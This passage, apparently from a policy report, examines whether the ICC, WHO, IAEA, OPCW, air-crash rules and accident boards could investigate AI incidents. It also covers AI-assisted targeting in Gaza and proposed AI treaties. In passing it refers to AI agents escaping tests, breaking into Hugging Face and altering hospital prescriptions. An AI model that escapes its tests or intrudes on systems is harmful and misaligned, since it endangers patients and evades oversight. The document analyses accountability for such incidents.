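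The US sanctions do not yet block all dealings with the court. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the US Treasury issued four licences allowing some dealings over telecommunications, software, pensions and detainees. The court had begun moving its office computers from Microsoft to open-source programs, and its deputy prosecutor said all investigations would continue. The Netherlands has asked the European Union to prepare a "blocking" measure, which would forbid European companies to obey the sanctions. Human Rights Watch and three other groups had already sued in a US federal court in August to strike down the sanctions' legal basis.

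It is hard to say whether the pressure has changed any decision. In 2021 the prosecutor set aside the allegations against American forces in Afghanistan to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources. Outlook India describes that part of the investigation as closed, while Gulf News reports that Washington still worries about it. But the court issued its warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024, while American politicians were openly threatening sanctions.

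### Why most AI incidents fall outside the court

In the invented case of the Perth hospital, an agent run from San Francisco altered forty prescriptions. Australia is a member of the court and the alterations took place on computers there, so the court might well have territorial jurisdiction, but the case would fail almost every other requirement.

Article 25 allows the court to try only human beings ("natural persons"), so it cannot try the company that developed the agent, or the agent itself. It could convict an engineer or executive only of one of the four crimes it covers. Altering prescriptions is not a war crime outside an armed conflict, and it can be a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires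 them to interpret ambiguous definitions in the suspect's favour.

The mental element rules out most of the remaining cases. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that an agent might escape from a test is not enough. An engineer who ignores a warning may be reckless or negligent, and a national court could try them for that, but the ICC could not.

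Suppose two countries are at war and an officer uses the AI agent to corrupt the enemy's hospital records so that patients die. The officer could be guilty of a war crime. The definition of the crime doesn't depend on whether AI was used, though its use might make the case harder to prove.

### The prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

The prosecutor's office set out this approach in a December 2025 policy. *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (ICC Office of the Prosecutor, 2025) commits the office to treating crimes committed through digital means on an equal basis with others. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not widen the court's jurisdiction. Ordinary hacking, fraud and identity theft stay outside it unless they form part of one of the four crimes, help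 someone commit one, or interfere with the court's own proceedings. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore not qualify.

*Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), a study for the London research institute Chatham House, identifies legal questions that remain open even in wartime. Governments disagree about whether disabling a computer without physical damage counts as an "attack", and about whether data are an "object" that the laws of war protect. The prosecutor's office takes no position on whether data alone are an object, but considers that deleting data can be a war crime if it could lead to civilian deaths or damage to a civilian object. By that standard, an operation that erased hospital records would be easier to prosecute than one that stole them.

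The policy's most useful passage for AI concerns companies. The court cannot charge a corporation, but the prosecutor's office may contact one directly if it has reason to believe that the firm or its staff are involved in a crime. It can tell them of their alleged role, which the policy calls "putting them on notice", and prompt the firm to hold an internal inquiry. Notice makes it harder to plead ignorance later, for example if executives keep supplying targeting software to an army after the prosecutor has warned them that soldiers are using it to attack civilians.

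Knowledge may still not be enough to convict a supplier. Article 25 punishes someone who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and a supplier's purpose is usually profit. A different clause might fit better, since it covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends. Just Security advises technology companies that supply armed forces, including with AI tools, to consider the risk of complicity before they sign a contract.

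The office consulted outsiders while drafting the policy. In its *Position Paper* of May 2025, the court's bar association (ICCBA) criticised the draft for grouping AI with other digital tools and asked for clearer criteria on when the prosecutor would open an AI case on their own initiative. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the final version acknowledges the need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility. That question remains unresolved, and no public case has yet focused on cyber-enabled crimes.

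### AI-assisted targeting in war

The strongest candidate for an AI case at the court is an army's use of software to choose whom or what to attack. AI laws often exempt military systems, so international criminal law may be one of the few bodies of law that apply.

The best-known example comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said that a person often spent only about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It did not release the records of individual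 strikes that could confirm or refute either account.

The court has an open investigation that covers Gaza because Palestine joined the court in 2015. Its public descriptions of the charges against Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant include starvation and attacks on civilians, but do not mention AI.

Wilmshurst and colleagues' view implies that an operator who understands such a system poorly is safer from prosecution. They consider an operator who receives a list of supposed military networks from an AI program, has little time to approve it, and cannot check how the program reached its conclusions. If the system then hits a civilian network, they think the operator is unlikely to be guilty of directing an attack against civilian objects, because the operator neither intended nor foresaw that result.

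A commander who knows the error rate is at greater legal risk. If 10% of the names are wrong and the army attacks thousands of the people named, it will almost certainly kill some by mistake. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware civilians would die "in the ordinary course of events". The defence would reply that the commander was always aiming at militants, and that the crime of directing attacks against civilians requires civilians to be the target. Both arguments are plausible, and the court has not ruled on how they apply to AI.

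The prosecutor could instead charge the commander with launching an attack knowing that it would cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. This charge does not require civilians to be the target. But the prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew and expected for a particular strike, and an error rate for the whole system is weak evidence of that.

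Article 28 also makes military commanders responsible if they failed to act when they should have known that their forces were committing crimes. This is easier to prove than actual knowledge. However, someone in those forces must have committed a crime, and if every operator honestly trusted the software, there may have been none. The ICCBA asked the prosecutor to explain how this rule applies when an AI system stands between the commander and the decision.

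Some national courts could go further. Wilmshurst and colleagues point out that the earlier international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. A national court that follows that rule might convict a commander who knowingly took an unjustified risk. Many countries also let their courts try war crimes committed anywhere in the world.

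A court hearing a case about AI targeting would need the army's list of targets, the time each check took, the reported error rate and the orders that followed. A state outside the ICC generally has no duty to hand over this evidence, and members can invoke special procedures to protect national security. A state's refusal to share evidence does more damage in a targeting case than in many other war crimes cases, because witnesses and satellite images can show that a bomb hit a house, but not why a computer selected it.

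### A model for an AI treaty?

Some lawyers think the court's design is more promising than its jurisdiction. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce considers who would enforce a hypothetical treaty limiting the development of dangerous AI. Arms control bodies mainly supervise governments, but private companies do most AI development. Pearce argues that negotiators should study the ICC because it is the leading example of an international body that enforces rules against people and not only states.

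Pearce would borrow two of the court's features. National authorities could still have priority, with an international body stepping in only when a developer's own government failed to act. The court's rules on cooperation could also help, because a developer's staff, offices and data centres may be in several countries. He warns that without international oversight, a company could do forbidden work in a country with lax rules and profit from it elsewhere.

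Pearce acknowledges that the court tries individuals, while an AI treaty would mainly need to bind companies, and that the crimes it tries are far more heinous than exceeding a limit on computing power. He also thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court.

The first two problems look fixable. A treaty could provide for fines on companies, as the EU's AI Act does, without requiring proof of criminal intent. A body that only established what had happened would have to prove even less.

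Consent is a harder problem. The Bangladesh/Myanmar ruling suggests an attractive rule for AI, under which a country could refer an incident if the harm was completed on its territory, wherever the developer was based. Australia could then have referred the Medicare break-in on its own. But the ruling concerned a crime in which people physically cross a border, and online harm can reach almost every country at once. A contributor to the NUS Centre for International Law's symposium on the draft cyber policy cautioned against reading territorial jurisdiction too broadly in cyberspace. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by defining the required territorial link, for example as unauthorised access to a computer in a member state.

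Such a rule would let an investigation open, but it would not get investigators the developer's logs. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, as it has stayed outside the ICC, an American company could refuse to provide them, and Washington could sanction the investigators. The treaty's members could make access to their markets depend on cooperation, which would give them some leverage that the ICC lacks, but that pressure would hardly work on a military laboratory.

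## What do other international bodies do when a state refuses?

Unlike the International Criminal Court, bodies that deal with disease, weapons, air crashes or pollution can open an inquiry without showing that someone may have committed a crime. Several can do so over a government's objection, but their inspectors still need its permission to enter the country. If the government refuses, the body can warn other states, treat the refusal itself as a breach, or look for evidence outside the government's control.

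### Outbreaks that a government does not report

Under rules from 1969, the World Health Organization (WHO) depended on governments to report outbreaks. After China concealed the spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003, states rewrote the rules as the International Health Regulations of 2005. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text.

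Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets the WHO use reports from any source, such as a doctor or a news site. Countries should also tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, about a health risk they have identified abroad if infected people or contaminated goods have crossed a border. Informants get limited protection, because the WHO must share the information with member states and may keep its source confidential only "where it is duly justified".

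Under Article 10 of the International Health Regulations, the WHO must ask the government concerned to verify a report of a possible international emergency. The government has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. The WHO also offers to help assess the risk. If the government declines and the danger is great enough, the WHO "should" tell other states what it knows, a change from "may" that took effect in September 2025.

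Article 11 of the International Health Regulations gives governments a reason to report. The WHO generally cannot share what a government has officially reported until the WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few other conditions. This restriction does not cover information from unofficial sources, so a government that stays silent has less control over what others learn than one that reports. Most AI developers, by contrast, have more control if they stay silent.

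The WHO used these powers in Tanzania in 2019. On 10 September it learned of unofficial reports that someone had died of suspected Ebola in Dar es Salaam and immediately asked the government to verify them, according to the WHO statement quoted in Global & Disaster Medicine's *The WHO is getting nervous about Ebola in Tanzania*. Tanzania replied on 14 September that it had no Ebola cases but did not say what had made people ill, as WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Tanzanian authorities inform WHO they have no cases of Ebola* (2019) notes. A week later the WHO publicly complained that Tanzania was withholding information, in what CIDRAP's *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases* called an unusual statement. UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case* reports that the WHO still lacked the information it needed after several requests.

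The WHO's public statement warned other countries of a possible Ebola outbreak in Tanzania, but the WHO could not get samples from the patients without the government's help. Nobody confirmed an Ebola case there. If the government was telling the truth in denying any Ebola cases, the statement put Tanzania's tourism and trade at risk over a rumour, though the government could have limited that risk by saying what the illness was.

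After the coronavirus pandemic began, an independent panel recommended letting the WHO publish outbreak information immediately, without a country's approval. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* describes a more cautious proposal from a committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations. Under that proposal, the WHO would have shared unverified information about a significant risk if the information was already public and the government had not answered. The amendments' change from "may" to "should" falls short of what the panel wanted, and it does not bind the United States, which rejected the amendments in July 2025.

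A government cannot veto the WHO's declaration of an international emergency. The director-general must consult the government, but if they disagree after 48 hours, the director-general decides after hearing from a committee of experts. Neither the consultation nor the declaration gives the WHO a right to enter the country.

### North Korea and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. If it considers a government's information inadequate, it can request a "special inspection" of places it does not normally visit, without a referral from another state.

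The best-known request followed North Korea's declaration that it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that samples of the plutonium and the waste did not fit that account, so North Korea might have had grams or kilograms more plutonium than it had declared. The agency wanted to examine two sites that it thought were connected with nuclear waste. Inspectors had briefly visited one, apparently a single-storey building under military control, and later learned that it had a lower level they had not seen.

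The agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally asked for access on 9 February 1993. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. Blix replied that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection. On 25 February the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, declared access "essential and urgent". North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four days later it refused to receive the inspectors. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

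The Board found that North Korea had denied access it was obliged to give, and that the agency therefore could not verify where the material had gone. It did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. Los Angeles Times (1993) reports that Blix was still stressing this distinction in November, when the UN General Assembly voted 140 to 1 to urge North Korea to cooperate. Investigators of an AI incident could make the same kind of finding without seeing a developer's logs. They would only need to show that they had a right to the logs, asked for them and did not get them.

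Even after the finding, the IAEA never got into the building to carry out the special inspection. In May 1993, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. A year later, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from checking the reactor's history, according to Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. A deal with the United States froze the programme from late 1994, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

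### The chemical weapons inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each of its 193 members a stronger right. A member that doubts another's compliance can start by asking the treaty's 41-state Executive Council to get an explanation. Article IX (published by the US government as *CWC Treaty Article 09*) requires the Council to forward the question within 24 hours and the other state to answer within ten days.

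The member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a particular site, giving its reasons for suspecting a breach of the convention. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours that the demand is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision.

Most international bodies need a majority to start an inquiry. Here, a powerful state cannot stop one even with ten or twenty allies, because stopping it takes a very large majority.

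The accused state has agreed in advance to accept such inspections. It can negotiate over which rooms and papers the inspectors see, but it must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under the detailed rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any buildings.

As of 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, confirms this in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had also never used the convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use.

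The risks to the accuser probably explain much of this. A state that demands an inspection must reveal some of what it knows, which may expose a spy or a listening device. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the owner has cleaned the site, the accused state can claim innocence. It can also demand an inspection of the accuser in return. The Council can consider making a state pay for an abusive request. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it without ever asking for an inspection.

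Members have also used easier procedures. The OPCW notes that they have asked for ad hoc missions instead of challenge inspections, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the British government asked the OPCW to check its identification of the nerve agent. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* lists a challenge inspection as another option under the treaty. But inspectors in Russia would have had to find the right laboratory, while the British samples were already available.

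*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after a suspected chemical attack in Douma. A request would have had a much stronger legal basis than the airstrikes, but it might not have produced evidence any faster. An OPCW team was already on its way and reached Damascus on the day of the airstrikes, but security problems kept it from visiting the site for another week.

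The OPCW trains for challenge inspections, but its preparations depend on information from member states. As of May 2025, 51 had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 20 had not given usable information about visas.

### How the OPCW came to name those responsible

The OPCW's director-general can start an investigation into serious allegations without a member's request, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), and a team can leave within 24 hours. But for years the organisation established only whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, and left it to a joint body with the UN to decide who was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, ended that arrangement in November 2017 by vetoing its renewal in the Security Council.

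The members of the OPCW then voted 82 to 24, in June 2018, to give the job to the organisation's own staff. Russia objected, among other things, that the decision intruded on the Security Council's powers and that 111 of the 193 members had not supported it (Orakhelashvili, 2020). The second objection is weak because the convention requires two thirds of those present and voting, so absences and abstentions do not count as votes against. Whether the convention allowed the new task at all is a more serious legal question.

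In 2020 the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the organisation's staff had never formally accused a member of using such weapons before. In April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. According to The Trench, this was the first use of the treaty's sanctions provision.

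The investigators could not force Syria to admit them, and the sanctions did not bring down its government. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and Syria has since cooperated. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, the UK welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August and the restoration of Syria's rights. It also asked Sudan to finish its national investigation of reported chemical weapons use and share the findings, but did not announce a challenge inspection.

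Even a large country can lose political support by opposing an inquiry. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 by a single vote. When it ran again in November 2026, it received 46 votes, compared with 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. The war in Ukraine no doubt influenced many of those votes, so they do not measure opinion about chemical weapons alone.

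### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. The General Assembly set up this mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. The Secretary-General keeps a list of experts and laboratories but has no permanent team of inspectors. The mechanism is especially important for biological weapons because the treaty that bans them created no equivalent of the OPCW.

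The UN's process for investigating alleged chemical attacks had its hardest test in Syria in 2013, before Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, an account by the mission's leader, describes reports from March that sarin had killed about 20 people near Aleppo. Several governments asked for an inspection, including Syria's, which blamed rebels. But Syria wanted the team to look only at that attack, while the UN also wanted to examine sites that other countries had named. The inspectors did not arrive until 18 August.

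Three days later a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The team was staying a few kilometres away and reached the area on 26 August. Within three weeks it had confirmed the use of sarin. It had less direct evidence about the March attack, which it had come to investigate, because it never visited that site.

The mission's task was to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, and it did not name a culprit. That limit probably made it easier for Syria to let the team in, because each side could expect the other to be blamed. An AI developer might likewise accept investigators who establish how an agent escaped but do not decide who was at fault.

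A state can also complain to the Security Council under the biological weapons treaty. Russia did this in October 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

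### Collecting evidence before a court exists

By December 2016 Russia had vetoed six Security Council resolutions on Syria, including one that would have referred the war to the International Criminal Court. That month the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that gathers and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Syria.

D'Alessandra's *UN Accountability Mandates in International Justice* calls this an unprecedented step. The body prepares case files to the standard a criminal court requires, but it cannot charge anyone and is not part of any court. It gives its files to national or international courts that have jurisdiction now or may have it later. The Security Council soon created a similar body for crimes by the Islamic State group, and the UN Human Rights Council created one for Myanmar. In June 2023 the General Assembly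 added a separate institution to look for Syria's missing people, but it does not investigate who was responsible.

Syria did not let the evidence body in while Bashar al-Assad was in power. The body worked from abroad, using documents that activists had smuggled out, testimony from refugees and material from governments. It helped European prosecutors with their own cases. Its staff first visited Damascus in December 2024, after Assad fell.

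A UN body like this depends on sources willing to share evidence, because the General Assembly cannot order a state to hand over files. It also takes time to set up. The war in Syria had lasted more than five years before the vote, and some evidence had surely disappeared by then. D'Alessandra therefore argues for a permanent UN investigative body, which would not have to hire staff and build its systems from nothing for each new crisis.

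### Which country investigates an air crash?

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where an aircraft crashed to investigate, though it can delegate the work to another country. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each appoint a representative, who may visit the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights. Gomez and colleagues note that the rules also require near misses to be investigated, without assigning blame.

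The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, even if the cause lies elsewhere. When an Azerbaijani airliner was damaged over Russia in December 2024 and crashed in Kazakhstan, Kazakhstan ran the investigation. The following October, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the plane.

If the country of the crash does nothing, Annex 13 now lets other countries ask to take over the investigation. The country of registration has the first claim, followed by the countries of the operator, the designer and the manufacturer. If the country of the crash agrees, or does not reply within 30 days, the country that asked should investigate with whatever information it can get. A refusal still blocks the request. No AI law in force distinguishes silence from refusal in this way, although it would be useful when a government ignores letters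 from an affected state.

The rules for domestic flights are looser. In August 2023 a Brazilian-built jet carrying the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin crashed on a flight within Russia. Brazil's investigators offered to take part in an investigation. Russia told them it would not open one under the international rules for the time being, and Brazil could not force it to.

### MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. The wreckage lay in territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Ukraine had the right to lead the investigation but handed the lead to the Dutch Safety Board within a week. The UN Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, demanded safe access to the site.

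Fighting kept the Dutch investigators from recovering wreckage until November. In the meantime they used the flight recorders, photographs and radar and satellite data. They concluded in October 2015 that a warhead from a Russian-made Buk missile system had exploded beside the cockpit. Russia took part in the investigation and disputed the result. It told the board that it had not kept its raw radar data, then announced in September 2016 that it had found some.

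The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint team of prosecutors and detectives to find out who fired the missile. The team used intercepted phone calls, witnesses and pictures from social media to trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a proposal for an international tribunal. The Dutch prosecuted four suspects in their own courts, and in November 2022 judges convicted three of them in their absence. Russia has not handed any of them over.

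Australia and the Netherlands also brought a case against Russia before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. Russia withdrew from the case in June 2024, but the council continued and ruled against Russia in May 2025.

Russia's veto blocked one court, but the investigations went ahead. They succeeded largely because the wreckage, the bodies and many of the witnesses were outside Russia. The investigators learned much less about what happened inside the Russian chain of command, including who gave the order and why. Hugging Face faced the same limit when it investigated its break-in from its own logs.

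### A treaty that lets states report themselves

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its compliance procedure can start in three ways. A country can report concerns about another country's compliance, with supporting information. The treaty's secretariat can raise a possible breach it notices in its own work if the country involved does not resolve the matter, usually within three months. A country can also report that it cannot meet its own obligations despite its best efforts.

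A committee of ten countries then reviews the case and makes recommendations to all the members. The members can offer the country money and technical help, issue a caution or suspend some of its rights under the treaty. The committee can visit a country only if that country invites it.

A state that reports its own failure to comply can receive help. In 1995 Russia and several other countries of the former Soviet bloc warned that they would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty's members agreed to support Russia's phase-out but restricted its exports of the chemicals, over its objection. International funding helped Russia close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

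Outsiders cannot start a formal review. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese factories that admitted using it, and scientists later used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Like the researchers who found agents' posts on the German wiki, these investigators could only publish their findings. China tightened its enforcement and emissions fell, apparently without the members ever formally finding it in breach. Publicity worked partly because the gas drifted across the border, where others could measure it.

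### Triggers, vetoes and refusals compared

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can block it | What happened when a state refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO request for verification | The WHO, using a report from any source | Nobody can block the request, but the government controls access | Tanzania gave incomplete answers in 2019; the WHO went public |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The government can refuse entry, in breach of its agreement | North Korea refused in 1993; the agency reported it to the Security Council and never inspected |
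| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Any member of the treaty | 31 of the 41 Executive Council members | Not tested, as nobody has requested one |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member can ask; the Secretary-General decides | The host government can refuse entry | Syria disputed the scope in 2013 and delayed the team for months |
| UN evidence body for Syria | The General Assembly, by vote | No single state could block its creation; Syria could refuse entry | The body collected evidence abroad until the government fell |
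| Air accident investigation under Annex 13 | The country of the crash, or another that it lets take over | The country of the crash can refuse to delegate | Russia declined to investigate the Prigozhin crash under the rules; Brazil could not take over |
| Montreal Protocol review | The country itself, another member or the secretariat | Nobody can block the review, but visits need an invitation | Russia objected to trade limits in 1995; the members adopted them |

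### Do proposals for an international AI body include a trigger?

Some AI incidents would fall within these procedures. The International Health Regulations define disease "irrespective of origin or source", so the WHO could ask about an outbreak of a pathogen designed with an AI model. Annex 13 would apply if an AI system caused an airliner to crash. But no international body has a comparable role when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system.

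China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, outlines a possible design in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). The organisation would be a treaty body, open to all states, that sets safety standards, monitors compliance and receives incident reports. Huang uses IAEA inspections as one model, but does not specify who could request an inquiry or what event would start one, and leaves military AI to other treaties. A council of affected communities, developers and governments would advise the organisation, which might help victims attract attention but would not give them standing.

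*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not an incident had occurred. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause the model's development if the risks were unacceptable. The other proposals the paper reviews set the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, well below the level in California's law. A developer could not avoid an audit by staying silent about an escape, but auditors would have to find the escape in the developer's records, and an incident involving a model below the threshold would not trigger an audit.

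A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, comes closest to the chemical weapons model. It would halt work towards AI far more capable than humans and provide for challenge inspections, which would let one state act on suspected violations by another. But these inspections are meant to catch secret development, so they might not cover a lawful test that went wrong.

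Other proposals focus on collecting information. In December 2025, 36 experts met in London to discuss how to prepare for serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists their ideas, including a shared international collection of incident reports that could reveal patterns no single country can see. They left open whether a report should automatically lead to action by a regulator or only be added to the record.

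### What the UN's AI bodies may do

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess existing research and publish a yearly summary. The resolution that created the panel requires this summary to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and others, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Both mandates cover only non-military AI.

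Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can investigate an incident, demand a company's logs or oblige a government to answer. The panel can discuss a published case in its reports, and a government can complain about a developer at the Dialogue, but an affected state has no right to findings from either body.

The Syrian precedent suggests that, without a new treaty, the General Assembly could create a body to collect and preserve evidence about an AI incident, even if the developer's home country objected. For the incidents of 2026, such a body could start with the posts on the German wiki, Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack and the access records of Australia's Medicare portal. It would still have to ask OpenAI for the agents' internal messages, and the company could refuse.

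## Who could investigate AI accidents independently?

No country appears to have a permanent body that can demand a developer's records after an AI accident and publish what went wrong. Accident boards do this after plane crashes and chemical explosions, to prevent a repeat rather than to punish anyone. In the AI incidents of 2026, developers and testers mostly investigated themselves or decided what outsiders could see. Three people carried out the most detailed outside inquiry, into the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the model that did most of the damage.

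### How accident boards work

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can open an investigation without a referral. The law requires it to investigate civil aircraft accidents. It also lets the board choose which road crashes to investigate and take on any other transport accident it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. Its investigators can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena witnesses and documents. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to enforce it.

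The NTSB began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because the department's decisions might contribute to the accidents the board investigated.

The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it brings in the companies involved. Under its "party system", a manufacturer or airline can join an investigation by supplying technical staff, but it cannot send lawyers or insurers. The companies help to gather and check facts and can propose findings. The board's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to steer investigators towards somebody else's mistake. The board can respond by cutting off the company's access to information or removing it from the investigation.

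In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. That June, after Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board stopped sharing information with the company. Investigators also lacked important records. Boeing could not produce a record of the work on the panel, newer footage had replaced the factory's security video, and the cockpit recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the accident. Subpoenas could not recover these records. Congress addressed part of the problem that year by requiring cockpit recorders that keep 25 hours of sound.

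The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence, including its finding on the cause. They can use the investigators' factual reports, including the measurements, but must prove fault themselves. The board also cannot order anyone to change anything. It can only make recommendations, which the secretary of transportation must answer within 90 days but can reject, and which companies do not have to answer.

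The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has similar powers and far less money, about $14 million a year. A determined company can resist it for years. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, resisted the board's subpoenas, arguing that the board had no authority over an offshore rig. An appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the board published the last volumes of its report in 2016.

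The CSB also had no reporting rule for most of its existence. Congress told it in 1990 to write one, but it didn't do so until 2020, after a court ordered it to. Companies now have eight hours to report a serious chemical release.

### Crashes of partly automated cars

The NTSB already investigates AI systems in the vehicles it covers. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found from the car's data that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It also examined Uber itself and found that the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system drove, and that the company's risk assessment procedures were inadequate.

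Five days after that crash, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation because the company published details while it was under way. The board finished its work without Tesla, but it had more trouble getting the company to act. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, it had asked six carmakers to restrict where drivers could use such systems and to monitor drivers' attention better. Five replied, but by February 2020 Tesla had gone 881 days without responding. Tesla strengthened its checks on drivers in December 2023, under pressure from the road safety regulator, in a recall of about two million cars.

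The NTSB can also investigate events in which nobody was hurt. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars, which had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. But it cannot investigate an AI agent that breaks into a software company, because that has nothing to do with transport.

### Boards that governments can close

In his 2026 budget, President Trump proposed closing the CSB by the end of September 2026, arguing that other agencies could do its work. His first administration had proposed this every year, but Congress had kept funding the board. In 2025 the spending committees of both chambers again voted to keep it. In May 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

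The United States also had a board that reviewed major hacks, and it would have suited the Hugging Face break-in better than either. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. Even so, it concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese hacks of American phone networks. It did not need a vote in Congress because the board had been set up under an executive order.

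### Six days at OpenAI

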